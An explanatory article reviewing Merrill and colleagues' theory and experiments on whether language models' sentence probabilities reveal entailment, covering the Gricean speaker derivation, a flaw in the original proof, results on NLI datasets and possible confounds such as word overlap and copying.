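# Can Next-Word Prediction Teach Entailment? The Test by William Merrill and Colleagues

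## Why might predicting the next word teach a model what follows from what?

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict the next word of a text. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training also teaches a model about entailment, which is when one sentence follows from another. They found that the probabilities models give to pairs of sentences help detect entailment well above chance, though imperfectly. The theory behind their test predicted that an entailed sentence would be an unlikely continuation, but on most of their data entailed sentences were more likely continuations than sentences that were not entailed.

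William Merrill, Norihito Naka and Tal Linzen, then at New York University, and Zhaofeng Wu and Yoon Kim, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published this work in August 2024 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The theory came from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), who proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, if people talk in a certain idealised way, the probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which. Merrill is now an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and does research part-time at the Allen Institute for AI, according to TTIC's staff page, *Dr. William Merrill*.

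### How speakers leave traces of meaning in text

Linguists often treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true. Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with four situations, in which John has no cats, one, two or three. "John has at least two cats" is true in the last two situations, and "John has at least one cat" is true in the last three. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true, so the first sentence about John entails the second. In a test of entailment, x is called the premise and y the hypothesis. The two contradict each other if no situation makes both true, and the pair is neutral if x neither entails nor contradicts y.

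That definition doesn't involve probability, but a language model outputs only probabilities. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of each word in a text gives the probability of the whole text. For a text of two sentences, x followed by y, this is their co-occurrence probability, written p(xy). It is far from obvious why a relation between sets of situations should affect these probabilities, because the situation a writer has in mind never appears in the training data. In an example from the 2022 paper, a Viking hero is more likely than someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit to write "We swung our swords", but the training data reflects only the average over all such writers.

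Predicting the next word might teach a model what follows from what because of the way people talk. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence. "I have a cat" is also unlikely, because the reader already knows it. "One is orange" is acceptable, since it fits the first sentence and adds something. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described the habits behind these judgements as maxims of conversation. The maxims relevant here are that speakers try to be truthful, and to be informative without saying too much.

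People tend to avoid contradicting or repeating themselves, so a model that predicts whole sentences well, one word after another, must give low probability to contradictions and redundant sentences. A sentence is redundant when the text before it already entails it. To predict such text perfectly, a model would therefore need some implicit record of what entails what. Rarity alone does not identify entailment, because contradictions are also rare. The equation that Merrill and colleagues proved solves this problem by comparing the two sentences with a single sentence repeated, which is about as redundant as text can be.

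How important it would be to find entailment in a model depends on one's view of meaning. Some philosophers, known as inferentialists, hold that a sentence's meaning consists in what it follows from and what follows from it. On that view, a model whose probabilities settled every question of entailment would have fully captured meaning, and the 2022 paper credits an ideal language model with the meaning of sentences in this sense. For anyone who thinks meaning also requires a connection between words and things, entailment would not be enough.

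### The dispute over form and meaning

The American linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that patterns of co-occurrence in text could serve as the data for a theory of meaning. Textbooks tend to pair him with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who said that you know a word by the company it keeps. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read both closely and found that their theories of meaning differ in many ways. The entailment test applies Harris's idea to whole sentences.

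Bender and Koller (2020) took the opposite side in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system trained only on form, the observable string of words, cannot learn meaning even in principle, because meaning relates that string to something outside it. In their best-known thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, studies the conversation for as long as it likes, then cuts one speaker off and answers in that person's place. One day the remaining islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has grabbed a couple of sticks, and that she needs advice. Bender and Koller expect the reply to be useless, because the octopus has never encountered a bear, a stick, or anything else on land.

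Bender and Koller also considered a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They argued that it could not learn to execute programs, because the text of a program contains no information about how to run it. But programmers also write unit tests, short pieces of code which assert that a given input produces a given output, and those assertions are nearly always true. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, pointed out that completing the line "assert that f(x) equals ..." in effect means computing f(x). Bender and Koller had granted that unit tests offer weak evidence about meaning, but said that a human developer would need to equip the learner to recognise them. Michael disagreed, arguing that assertions are easy to recognise from their form alone and that completing them is simply part of predicting the next word.

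The linguist Christopher Potts made a similar case for ordinary language in the same year. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues drew on his argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They suggested that people's bias towards true statements works somewhat like assertions in code, so a sentence should appear more often where it is true. In a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts and five co-authors concluded that scepticism about future models may be premature because they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, though they added that success was by no means obvious.

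Truthfulness is an imperfect guide, however, because people report what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. "Pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk". Michael suggested that a model might learn even from this, by encoding the obvious facts in order to predict that nobody will mention them. The entailment test relies on much the same idea, except that people leave out what the preceding sentence already implies rather than what everyone knows. Michael also warned that if writers' habits are biased in some systematic way, a learner may be unable to separate those habits from the meaning of the text. That worry fully applies to a test that infers entailment from what people choose not to say.

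Early experiments on actual models did little to settle the argument. Bender and Koller had suggested that no model trained only on text could do simple arithmetic, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, soon answered their arithmetic questions correctly. Michael notes, however, that they meant the octopus to illustrate what is missing from a model's input, and that their thesis requires only that some sufficiently sensitive test would reveal the lack. Passing any number of tests therefore can't refute it. Proofs can do more to settle the argument, and there are proofs on both sides.

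### What the negative proofs rule out

Merrill and colleagues formalized the argument about unit tests in 2021. Their imaginary learner can consult an oracle that correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is better information than any real text provides. The learner must use a finite number of these answers to build a representation of each expression. A separate program must then be able to determine whether two expressions are equal from their representations and the context.

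If every expression in the language has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that the oracle identifies as equal to the given expression. The search stops at the same string for all expressions with the same value, so that string's position in the order can represent their meaning. The proof can be extended to other relations, including entailment, but this requires far larger representations.

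The procedure fails once values can vary with context. The 2021 paper constructs a family of languages made of short Python programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number m. The languages differ only in m, which may be infinite. When m is infinite, the oracle answers "true" for every n the learner tries. The learner has to stop somewhere, say at 1,000. A language in which m is 1,001 would have given the same answers, so the learner ends with the same representations for both languages, and they are wrong for one of them. The authors compare m to a cryptographic key. An agent that has m can work out every program in the language, but no finite number of questions to the oracle can replace it.

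The impossibility result is real but narrow. The authors state that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder to learn than code. They also require the learner to make no errors. The argument needs contexts of unlimited size, because with a cap on n, the learner can find what it needs to know about m by repeatedly halving the range. Most important here, the oracle models only one habit of speakers, their preference for truth, and the authors allow that other habits may leave further information in text. Avoiding redundancy is one such habit. A test that uses it to sort sentence pairs better than chance is consistent with the proof, which shows that no learner can be perfect on every language in a certain family.

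Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, reach a negative result by another route. They ask how often any system could recover what a speaker intends to convey, M, from the utterance U alone, without the context C that speaker and listener share. Their starting point is an identity from information theory:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

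The left side measures how uncertain the intended meaning remains for someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that persists even for a listener who shares the context, and the second is the part that context clears up. For a finite set of |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one then obeys

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1),

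where H₂(p), the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, is at most one bit. More training data cannot lift this ceiling, because it depends on how people use language and not on the system that reads it.

Mandarin offers a natural test, since its speakers can drop a pronoun when the context makes it clear. Someone who says the equivalent of "have chewing gum?" after dinner means "do *you* have chewing gum?", but the words alone do not show that. Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of them with a dropped pronoun, and trained decoders to identify the pronoun from the internal activations of six models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The bound put the best possible accuracy at about 0.93. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", reached 0.85, and the models did not do much better.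 All of them stayed well below the bound, though Cheng and Cotterell think it plausible that larger models would come closer. Some of what they count as context is linguistic, such as the earlier conversation, and a model that reads a whole document has access to it.

A strict limit on recovering intentions does not rule out a text-only test of meaning, because intended meaning and entailment are different targets. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the distinction, from the tradition that Grice began, between linguistic meaning, which an expression retains across contexts, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate by using it. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a co-worker. The word means a slab, but the builder uses it to mean "bring me the stone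 slab."

As the test defines it, entailment is part of linguistic meaning. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" whether the writer is explaining the hair on the sofa or turning down a kitten, so a reader can recognize the entailment without knowing why the person wrote. The case for the test relies on intentions only as a cause of the statistics. Very many writers share the general wish to be informative, which should make some pairs of sentences rarer than others, and the test doesn't require recovering any one writer's purpose. Linguistic meaning and intention are not completely separate, since whether "She left early" entails "Ana left early" depends on who "she" is, which only context can settle. For sentences that depend less on context, Cheng and Cotterell's bound can be correct even if the entailment test succeeds.

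According to Merrill and colleagues, the sceptics Bender and Koller held that understanding requires a model of communicative intent, or at least of conventional meanings, and that neither appears explicitly in the training data. The bound supports their claim about intent. But if entailment can be inferred from the probabilities of text, then at least some conventional meaning can be recovered from text alone, even though no text states it explicitly.

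## How does the test read entailment off sentence probabilities?

In their 2022 paper, Merrill and colleagues derived the test from assumptions about how a speaker chooses what to say next. They began with a speaker much simpler than any real person, because the link between probability and entailment is easiest to see in that case. They then gave the speaker a preference for short, informative sentences.

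### A speaker who picks true sentences at random

The simple speaker picks a sentence at random from all those that are true in the current situation, each with the same chance. The speaker then picks again in the same way, and may repeat a sentence. The end-of-text symbol, $, counts as true in every situation, so the speaker can always end the text by picking it. "True" here means that the speaker believes the sentence, so honest mistakes do not violate the assumption.

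For this speaker, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx).

In other words, someone who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Suppose, for example, that John has zero, one, two or three cats, each with probability 1/4, and that the language contains only "John has at least one cat", "at least two", "at least three" and $. If he has two cats, three of these options are true, so any particular sequence of two true options has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If he has three cats, all four are true and the probability is 1/16.

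| Cats | True options | "two", then "one" | "two", then "two" | "two", then "three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Average | | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.016 |

"At least two" entails "at least one", and the two averages match. "At least two" doesn't entail "at least three", so the average with "at least three" loses the contribution from the situation where John has exactly two cats.

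The general proof works the same way. Only situations where x is true contribute to p(xx) or p(xy). Each contributes equally to both if y is also true, and only to p(xx) if y is false. So p(xy) cannot exceed p(xx), and the two are equal only if y is true wherever x is. For this speaker, no continuation is more likely than an entailed sentence. Entailed sentences become comparatively rare only when speakers try to be informative.

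Real people do care about that. The simple speaker is also mathematically impossible, since a natural language has infinitely many sentences and nobody can choose among infinitely many true ones with equal probability.

### A speaker who weighs information against cost

The replacement is the Gricean speaker, who in situation w produces a text z with probability

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)).

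The sign ∝ means "proportional to". I(z; w) is the information that z gives a listener, c(z) is the cost of producing it, and α is a positive number that sets how much information matters relative to cost. The cost can be any measure that adds up across sentences, such as length. The formula extends the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how speakers choose their words.

Merrill and colleagues measure information by imagining a listener who assigns a probability to every situation. The information in a text is the logarithm of the probability the listener gives the actual situation after hearing the text, minus the logarithm of the probability before (all logarithms here are natural). Suppose John has three cats and the listener starts with a probability of 1/4 on each number from zero to three. Hearing "at least two" raises the probability of the actual situation to 1/2, so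 the information is log 2, or about 0.69. If the speaker then adds "at least one", the listener's probabilities don't change, so the added information is zero. A false sentence would reduce the probability of the actual situation to zero, making its information minus infinity, so the speaker never says one, even without a separate rule requiring truthfulness.

Once the speaker has said x, the probability of going on to y depends only on what y adds:

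p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

The test assumes that listeners take in every sentence completely, so hearing something again never helps. Merrill and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that real listeners miss things and that speakers sometimes repeat themselves for that reason.

### What the four terms do

A test can't use this formula directly, because the situation w, the listener and the cost are all invisible in a corpus. Merrill and colleagues found a combination of probabilities in which the cost cancels and the rest depends only on the information that y adds to x. It is the entailment score:

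log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The first pair of terms compares the probability of saying y after x with the probability of stopping after x. The difference between them will be low if y is redundant, but also if y is merely long or complicated, since such sentences are rare after anything.

The other two terms correct for that by making the same comparison after y itself. Repeating y adds no information and neither does stopping, so whatever separates p(yy) from p(y$) must come from cost alone:

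log p(yy) − log p(y$) = c($) − c(y)

A sentence is costly, on this account, to the extent that people are unlikely to say it twice rather than say it once and stop. The first pair of terms contains the same cost difference plus one other quantity, E(x, y):

log p(xy) − log p(x$) = E(x, y) + c($) − c(y)

Subtracting one line from the other leaves E(x, y), which is therefore the value of the whole score. In full,

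E(x, y) = log of the average of exp(α I(y | x; w)) over situations w,

where the average gives each situation a weight. The weight of a situation is the probability that the speaker was in it, given that the speaker said x and then stopped.

If x entails y, y adds nothing in any situation that x leaves open. Every term in the average is then exp(0) = 1, so the average is 1 and the score is log 1 = 0. Merrill and colleagues explained this more informally in 2024, writing that a score of 0 means y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself.

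### Where each kind of pair should fall

If x contradicts y, y is false in every situation that x leaves open, so every term in the average is 0 and the score is minus infinity. An imperfect model gives a large negative score instead. If x entails y, the score is 0. For neutral pairs, the theory predicts a score above 0, because a sentence that might be true and adds information is worth saying.

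This example, which is from neither paper, shows where the positive score comes from. Suppose John is equally likely to have only a cat, only a dog, both, or neither. The speaker can assert or deny either fact, or stop, and α is 5. Let x be "John has a cat" and y be "John has a dog". After x, the listener thinks two situations are equally likely, and y is true in one of them. When y is true, it raises the listener's probability for the actual situation from 1/2 to 1, so the information is log 2 and the term is exp(5 log 2) = 2⁵ = 32. When y is false, the term is 0. The two situations have equal weight by symmetry, so the average is 16 and the score is log 16, or about 2.8.

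The original test relies on this order. Leaving aside contradictions, a score near 0 counts as a sign of entailment and a higher score as a sign of its absence. Contradictions score below 0, so a single cut-off cannot separate entailment from everything else, even in theory.

### The error in the proof

Merrill and colleagues presented the theorem at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning in December 2022. As published, the theorem was that the score is 0 if and only if x entails y. The "if" is correct, but the "only if" is too strong, as they later acknowledged in an erratum.

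If the terms in the illustration above stay at 32 and 0, but the situation in which y is true has a weight of only 1/32, the average is 32 × 1/32 = 1 and the score is 0, although x doesn't entail y. With a smaller weight, the score is negative. In general, the score crosses 0 both where y is certain given x and where y is very unlikely given x but would be very informative if true. Merrill and colleagues call the second case near contradiction. In their example, x is "I'm not in North America" and y is "I'm in a US state", which are both true only in Hawaii.

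The mistake came from reusing the argument about the simple speaker. That argument works when situations can drop out of a sum but cannot add to it. For the Gricean speaker, y can add a great deal in one situation and subtract in another, so the two effects can cancel. The proof would have been sound if y could never give the listener negative information, but a sentence that may be false can do so. Without negative information, every term would be at least 1, and the average could be 1 only if every term were 1.

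The authors suggested in the erratum that near contradictions may be rare, but conceded that the test might still miss something fundamental about meaning. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues similarly assumed that near contradiction is unlikely, and so treated the score as effectively a test for entailment.

The example of John's cats suggests that the difficulty may reach further than that. "At least two" followed by "at least three" is a neutral pair, not close to contradictory. But if cost is ignored and α is 5, a Gricean speaker who knew that John had three cats would open with "at least three" about 96% of the time. Someone who says "at least two" and stops is therefore almost certainly thinking of exactly two cats, and the three-cat situation has a weight of only about 1/330. Multiplying that by 32 gives about 0.1, so the score is about −2.3, on the same side of 0 as a contradiction.

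The score also depends on α, the weight the speaker puts on information. In the example of the cat and the dog, lowering α from 5 to 1 reduces the term from 32 to 2, so the average is 1 and the score is 0. When α is below 1, the neutral pair scores lower than the entailed one. The prediction that neutral pairs score higher therefore depends on how strongly the speaker prefers to be informative and on which other sentences the speaker could have used. Regardless of both, an entailed pair produced by a Gricean speaker scores exactly 0, so any other score rules out entailment.

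### Does the argument depend on this particular speaker?

Real people are more complicated than Gricean speakers, so Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general theorem, which covers any model of a speaker and any relation between meanings, including entailment. Two ways of assigning meanings to the sentences of a language may disagree about which sentences entail which. If, for every such pair of assignments, the speaker would give at least one text a different probability under one than under the other, then some test based on probabilities alone gets every entailment right.

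If two assignments that disagree about entailment produced exactly the same probabilities, no test could tell them apart. If that never happens, the complete set of probabilities determines the entailments, and a test could in principle recover them from those probabilities.

The theorem does not supply such a test, however. A computer might not be able to run the test in a reasonable time, or at all, and the test might need the probabilities of all texts rather than four. Merrill and colleagues describe the condition as very weak, since it should hold for any speaker whose words depend on meaning at all. Taken literally, the condition is stronger than that, because every difference in entailment has to affect the probability of some text, including differences that involve sentences hardly anyone would use. The theorem makes it plausible that text contains the information needed to determine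 entailment, but it gives no reason to expect the four-term score in particular to work on human writing.

### How much text would counting require?

The most direct way to apply the test is to estimate each text's probability by counting how often it occurs in a large corpus. Because the score uses logarithms, these estimates have to be accurate in proportion to the true values. An estimate of one in a million for a text that occurs once in a billion is a tiny absolute error, but it changes the score by almost 7. The rarer the sentences are, the more data this accuracy requires.

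The authors worked out how much. They assumed that a writer has about twenty plausible choices for each next word, a figure based on GPT-3's performance, and that x and y are both true half of the time. For sentences of ℓ words, the number of training sentences that guarantees a sufficiently accurate score is then about

n = 128 × 21^(ℓ+1) / (δ ε²),

where ε is the error allowed in the score and δ is roughly the accepted chance of exceeding it. They set ε to 1 and δ to 0.1. Four-word sentences then need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much.

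These figures are probably optimistic. An error of 1 is large when the neutral pair about the dog differs from an entailed one by only 2.8, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take a hundred times more text. The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. Merrill and colleagues first give a pair of sentences twice the cost of a single one, but the final formula omits the doubling. Restoring it would raise the requirement for four-word sentences to about 2 × 10¹⁶. Either way, counting is hopeless for sentences of ordinary length, as Merrill and colleagues concluded.

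### A simulation with ideal speakers

A language model could get around the shortage because it can assign a probability to a text it has never seen. To check whether this helps, Merrill and colleagues built a miniature language whose meanings they knew completely. It has three situations and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of situations. One utterance is true only in the first situation, and another is true in the first two. The utterance that is true in all three carries no information and serves as the end-of-text symbol.

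A simulated Gricean speaker then generated texts about randomly chosen situations. Merrill and colleagues set α to 5 and the cost to 0.1 times the length, after finding that higher values produced very short texts and lower values produced long, repetitive ones. Their training sets ranged from 2 texts to 10 million. On each set, they compared raw counts with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two. They then computed the score for about 1.1 million pairs of x and y, each a sequence of up to six utterances.

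On average, entailed pairs scored much closer to 0 than non-entailed pairs. Scores for shorter sequences approached 0 with less data, as the theory predicts. The trigram model separated the two groups better than raw counts did, and sequence length affected it less, so even a very simple model can make up for some of the missing text.

This setting was favourable because the speaker was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions and the language had only seven utterances. The result shows that most non-entailed pairs are unlike the one about Hawaii, but it concerns averages, so some of those pairs could still have scored 0.

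### Why the authors expected neural models to fail

In 2022 Merrill and colleagues doubted that the success would carry over to the neural networks behind modern language models, mainly because of the term p(yy). Models are trained to predict typical text, which hardly ever contains the same sentence twice in a row, so a model can be badly wrong about such repetitions with almost no effect on its overall performance. But log p(yy) counts as much as any other term in the score. If a model overestimates the probability of a repetition by a factor of twenty, the score falls by 3, which is more than the difference between the neutral pair about the dog and an entailed pair.

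It is possible to avoid repetitions if one already knows the cost of each sentence. Entailment then corresponds to a simpler equation,

log p(x$) − log p(xy) = c(y) − c($),

which suffers from the same problem with near contradictions but can get by with less data. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply the cost. Length is an obvious candidate, but the theory does not specify what real speakers count as costly, and the repeated sentence was there precisely to reveal it.

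The authors therefore predicted that current models' training objective and the complexity of natural language would make entailment very hard to extract without an infeasible amount of data. They proposed testing this on large language models as the next step.

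## Does the test work on real language models?

In 2024 Merrill and colleagues ran the experiment that the 2022 paper proposed. They took sentence pairs with known labels, used language models to compute the four probabilities in the entailment score, and checked whether the score separated entailed pairs from the rest. They tried both the original test and a flipped test, in which a higher score indicates entailment.

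### The sentence pairs

Most of the pairs came from four broad-coverage datasets built by crowd workers: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459). If a dataset distinguished neutral pairs from contradictions, Merrill and colleagues labeled both as non-entailment.

They also made five datasets by filling templates with names and events from fixed lists. Each dataset isolates one construction, and the last column of the table shows which reading of the score worked better on it.

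| Dataset | Pairs | Premise | Entailed | Not entailed | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | 1,800 | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | Original |
| Quantifiers | 780 | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Flipped |
| Numbers | 260 | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly original |
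| Passives | 2,160 | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Flipped |
| Datives | 720 | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Flipped |

### The models and the measure

Merrill and colleagues used the smallest and largest public versions of six families of models: GPT-2 (117 million and 1.5 billion parameters), OPT (125 million and 66 billion), Llama-1 (7 and 65 billion), Vicuna (7 and 13 billion), Llama-2 (7 and 70 billion) and Llama-2-Chat (7 and 70 billion). These models date from 2019 to 2023, so they are far weaker than those of late 2026. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat were also trained further to be useful assistants. Merrill and colleagues caution that the theory may apply less well to such models, because their probabilities no longer come only from predicting what people write.

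Using a score to decide whether a pair is entailed requires a cut-off. The theory suggests a value near 0, but an error in a model's estimate of one of the four probabilities could shift every score up or down. Merrill and colleagues avoided choosing a cut-off by using ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the pairs rank. For the flipped test, ROC-AUC is the percent chance that a random entailed pair scores higher than a random non-entailed one, so guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. The original test ranks the same pairs in reverse, so a flipped ROC-AUC of 40 is equivalent to an original ROC-AUC of 60.

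Merrill and colleagues also needed to check that the score didn't just reflect length, since entailed hypotheses in crowd-written data may be systematically shorter or longer than others. Their baseline ranked pairs by the length of the premise or the hypothesis, in ascending or descending order, and they kept whichever of these four rankings did best on each dataset. This is a fair comparison for the flipped test, because they had also chosen the direction of the score after seeing the results.

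### Results on crowd-written sentences

The flipped test beat both chance and the length baseline across the broad-coverage datasets. With the largest Llama-2 model, entailed pairs in RTE generally scored higher than non-entailed pairs, but the two distributions overlapped, so the score is evidence about entailment but can't reliably decide individual cases.

On the broad-coverage data, models that predict text better had higher flipped ROC-AUCs. Merrill and colleagues measured prediction by the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen web text, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. This suggests that the reversal does not come only from the crude errors of weak models. If it did, one would expect it to fade as prediction improved.

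Merrill and colleagues also measured how flipped ROC-AUC changed during the training of a single model, Pythia-12b, whose developers released copies saved at many stages. The score increased as training went on. On RTE, MNLI and WaNLI, it rose sharply at about the same time, after around 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 500 training steps. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the model may have been learning general features useful for predicting entailment at that point. The simultaneous rise fits that idea, but it would fit equally well if the model had learned some simpler skill that helps on all three datasets.

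### Results on the templates

On the targeted datasets, which version of the test worked better depended on the construction. The flipped test worked better for passives, datives and quantifiers, and better language models tended to do better on it. The original test worked better for connectives, and mostly for numbers. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the original theory might apply only to some constructions.

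In the quantifier dataset, "None of the crops failed" contradicts the premise. The theory gives contradictions a score of minus infinity, so it also predicts that "Some of the crops failed" will score higher. The flipped test's success on this dataset is therefore not evidence against the theory.

The dative example has a similar problem. "Liam baked Noah" does not strictly contradict "Liam baked Noah a cake", but it describes something so unlikely that it resembles the near contradictions that the theory allows to score below 0. In the passive dataset, "Olivia was seen" is an ordinary sentence that may or may not be true after "Olivia saw Mia", so the passives are the clearest case of a reversal among the templates.

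These results support the theory less than they seem to. As the example of John's cats showed, a Gricean speaker who strongly prefers informative sentences can give "at least three" a lower score than an entailed sentence, which is the flipped order. The models mostly showed the opposite order, which matches the original test but not necessarily the speaker it was derived from. The dataset has only 260 pairs, all from one template, so it can't settle much either way.

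Merrill and colleagues do not test a simple alternative explanation for the results on connectives. "And" is much more common than "or", so "I saw James and Olivia" may be the more likely continuation whatever the two sentences mean. In theory, the score corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability of repeating y, which a rare word should lower by the same amount. But language models tend to copy text that has already appeared. Once "or" is in the first copy of the sentence, it may be easy to predict in the second, and the correction for its rarity largely disappears. The sentence with "and" would then score higher because of word frequency, which would look like success for the original test.

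### Letting the data choose the weights

The original test adds and subtracts the four log-probabilities with equal weight. Merrill and colleagues also used labelled data to estimate which weights would work best. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability of one of two classes. Its only inputs were the four log-probabilities.

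| | log p(xy) | log p(x$) | log p(yy) | log p(y$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Flipped test | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Learned signs, overall | − | + | + | − |

The learned signs match those of the flipped test, and Merrill and colleagues take this as evidence that the flipped direction is correct. But the signs support the flipped test only if the regression was predicting non-entailment. A negative weight on log p(xy) means that the class being predicted becomes less probable as y becomes a more likely continuation of x. If that class is entailment, more likely continuations make entailment less probable, as in the original test.

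Merrill and colleagues describe the regression as predicting entailment and don't specify how they coded the classes, but their other results fit only if it predicts non-entailment. They treat the original score as rising with non-entailment, and they define the flipped test by reversing its signs. On the same datasets, entailed pairs had higher original scores, so a regression showing the opposite would be very hard to explain. Anyone reusing these weights should still check the coding, because a mistake would reverse every classification.

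The weights on log p(xy) and log p(x$) were about equal and opposite, as in the flipped test. Those on log p(yy) and log p(y$) were generally smaller and less consistent across datasets. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this is due to copying. If models overestimate the probability of a repeated sentence, the regression can reduce the resulting error by giving log p(yy) less weight. The 2022 paper had already predicted problems with this term.

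Unlike the fixed score, the regression can also learn to use patterns that distinguish entailed hypotheses from others regardless of the premise, because two of its inputs, log p(yy) and log p(y$), depend only on the hypothesis. Merrill and colleagues found this happening with the templates, where some types of hypothesis occur only in entailed pairs, and they warn against reading much into the resulting weights. The method does not prevent this from happening with crowd-written data either.

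### Removing the contradictions

Merging neutral pairs with contradictions creates a problem for the main result, because under the theory every entailed pair scores higher than every contradiction and lower than every neutral pair. A model that followed the theory perfectly would therefore get a flipped ROC-AUC of exactly 50 on a dataset with equal numbers of entailed, neutral and contradictory pairs.

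Real models make errors, which could push the flipped ROC-AUC above 50 even if the theory were correct. The predicted gap between entailed and neutral pairs can be small, as with the cat and the dog, so modest errors will often reverse it. The gap between entailed pairs and contradictions is much larger. For instance, if an entailed pair outscored 95% of contradictions and 30% of neutral pairs, the flipped ROC-AUC would be 62.5. The flipped test would appear to work, even though most neutral pairs would still score higher than entailed ones, as the theory predicts.

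Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated all their analyses without the contradictions. The reversal remained, and they describe the results as qualitatively similar. But the link between a model's quality and its success on the flipped test was weaker in some cases, and the learned weights for MNLI were harder to interpret. The rerun makes it unlikely that contradictions caused the reversal, but suggests that they contributed to the relationship between better prediction and better detection of entailment.

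### Overlap, artifacts and copying

A score can separate entailed pairs from others while having little to do with entailment, most obviously if it reflects shared words. People often write an entailed hypothesis by deleting part of the premise, as when "John likes Baltimore a lot" becomes "John likes Baltimore". McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, showed how far this can mislead a system. They wrote pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story", where the second sentence consists of words from the first but does not follow from it. Five neural networks trained on MNLI classified 61 to 75% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly. On the 88 new pairs, none did better than 24%, although guessing would have given 50%. With negation words removed, the best result was 3%.

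Those networks had learned from labelled pairs that overlap usually means entailment. The language models in the entailment test had no labelled pairs to learn from, but overlap could still affect them through copying. If a premise has just mentioned John and Baltimore, a model will assign a higher probability to a hypothesis that reuses those words. Comparing y with its own repetition does not remove this advantage, since every sentence overlaps completely with itself. The entailment score might therefore partly measure how many of the hypothesis's words already appear in the premise. A length baseline doesn't detect this, and Merrill and colleagues did not include an overlap baseline.

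The passive sentences provide some evidence against this explanation. "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each share one name with "Olivia saw Mia" and are otherwise the same, yet the entailed sentence tended to score higher. Overlap cannot explain that difference, though a subtler cue might, such as Mia being the name mentioned last. For the broad-coverage datasets, overlap remains a plausible explanation. Better models do better on the test, but this does not rule out overlap, because they may also be better at predicting when a text will reuse its own words.

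Annotation artifacts are another possibility. The people who write the hypotheses have habits that can reveal the label even without the premise. McCoy and Linzen cite earlier findings that labels can be predicted from such habits with substantial accuracy. Merrill and colleagues present the length baseline as a control for such spurious correlations, but it covers only length. Word choice could still matter if, for example, contradictory hypotheses contain more negations and models assign those sentences lower probability. The score is supposed to cancel any effect of the hypothesis alone, but copying may prevent it from doing so completely, as with "and" and "or".

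The models might also detect that two sentences are related without detecting which one entails the other. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) examined this in RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For example, "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", but not the reverse. After training on such examples, RoBERTa scored 82.9 at distinguishing the correct direction from the reverse, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A version given only the hypothesis still scored 48.9, so artifacts probably accounted for much of the success. When the researchers instead trained the model to separate paraphrases from unrelated sentences, it became good at judging similarity but scored only 0.2 on direction.

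Some of the flipped test's success on crowd-written data may reflect how related the two sentences are, since an entailed hypothesis is usually about the same thing as its premise, while a neutral one often introduces something new. Merrill and colleagues did not score their pairs in both orders, which would have checked this directly.

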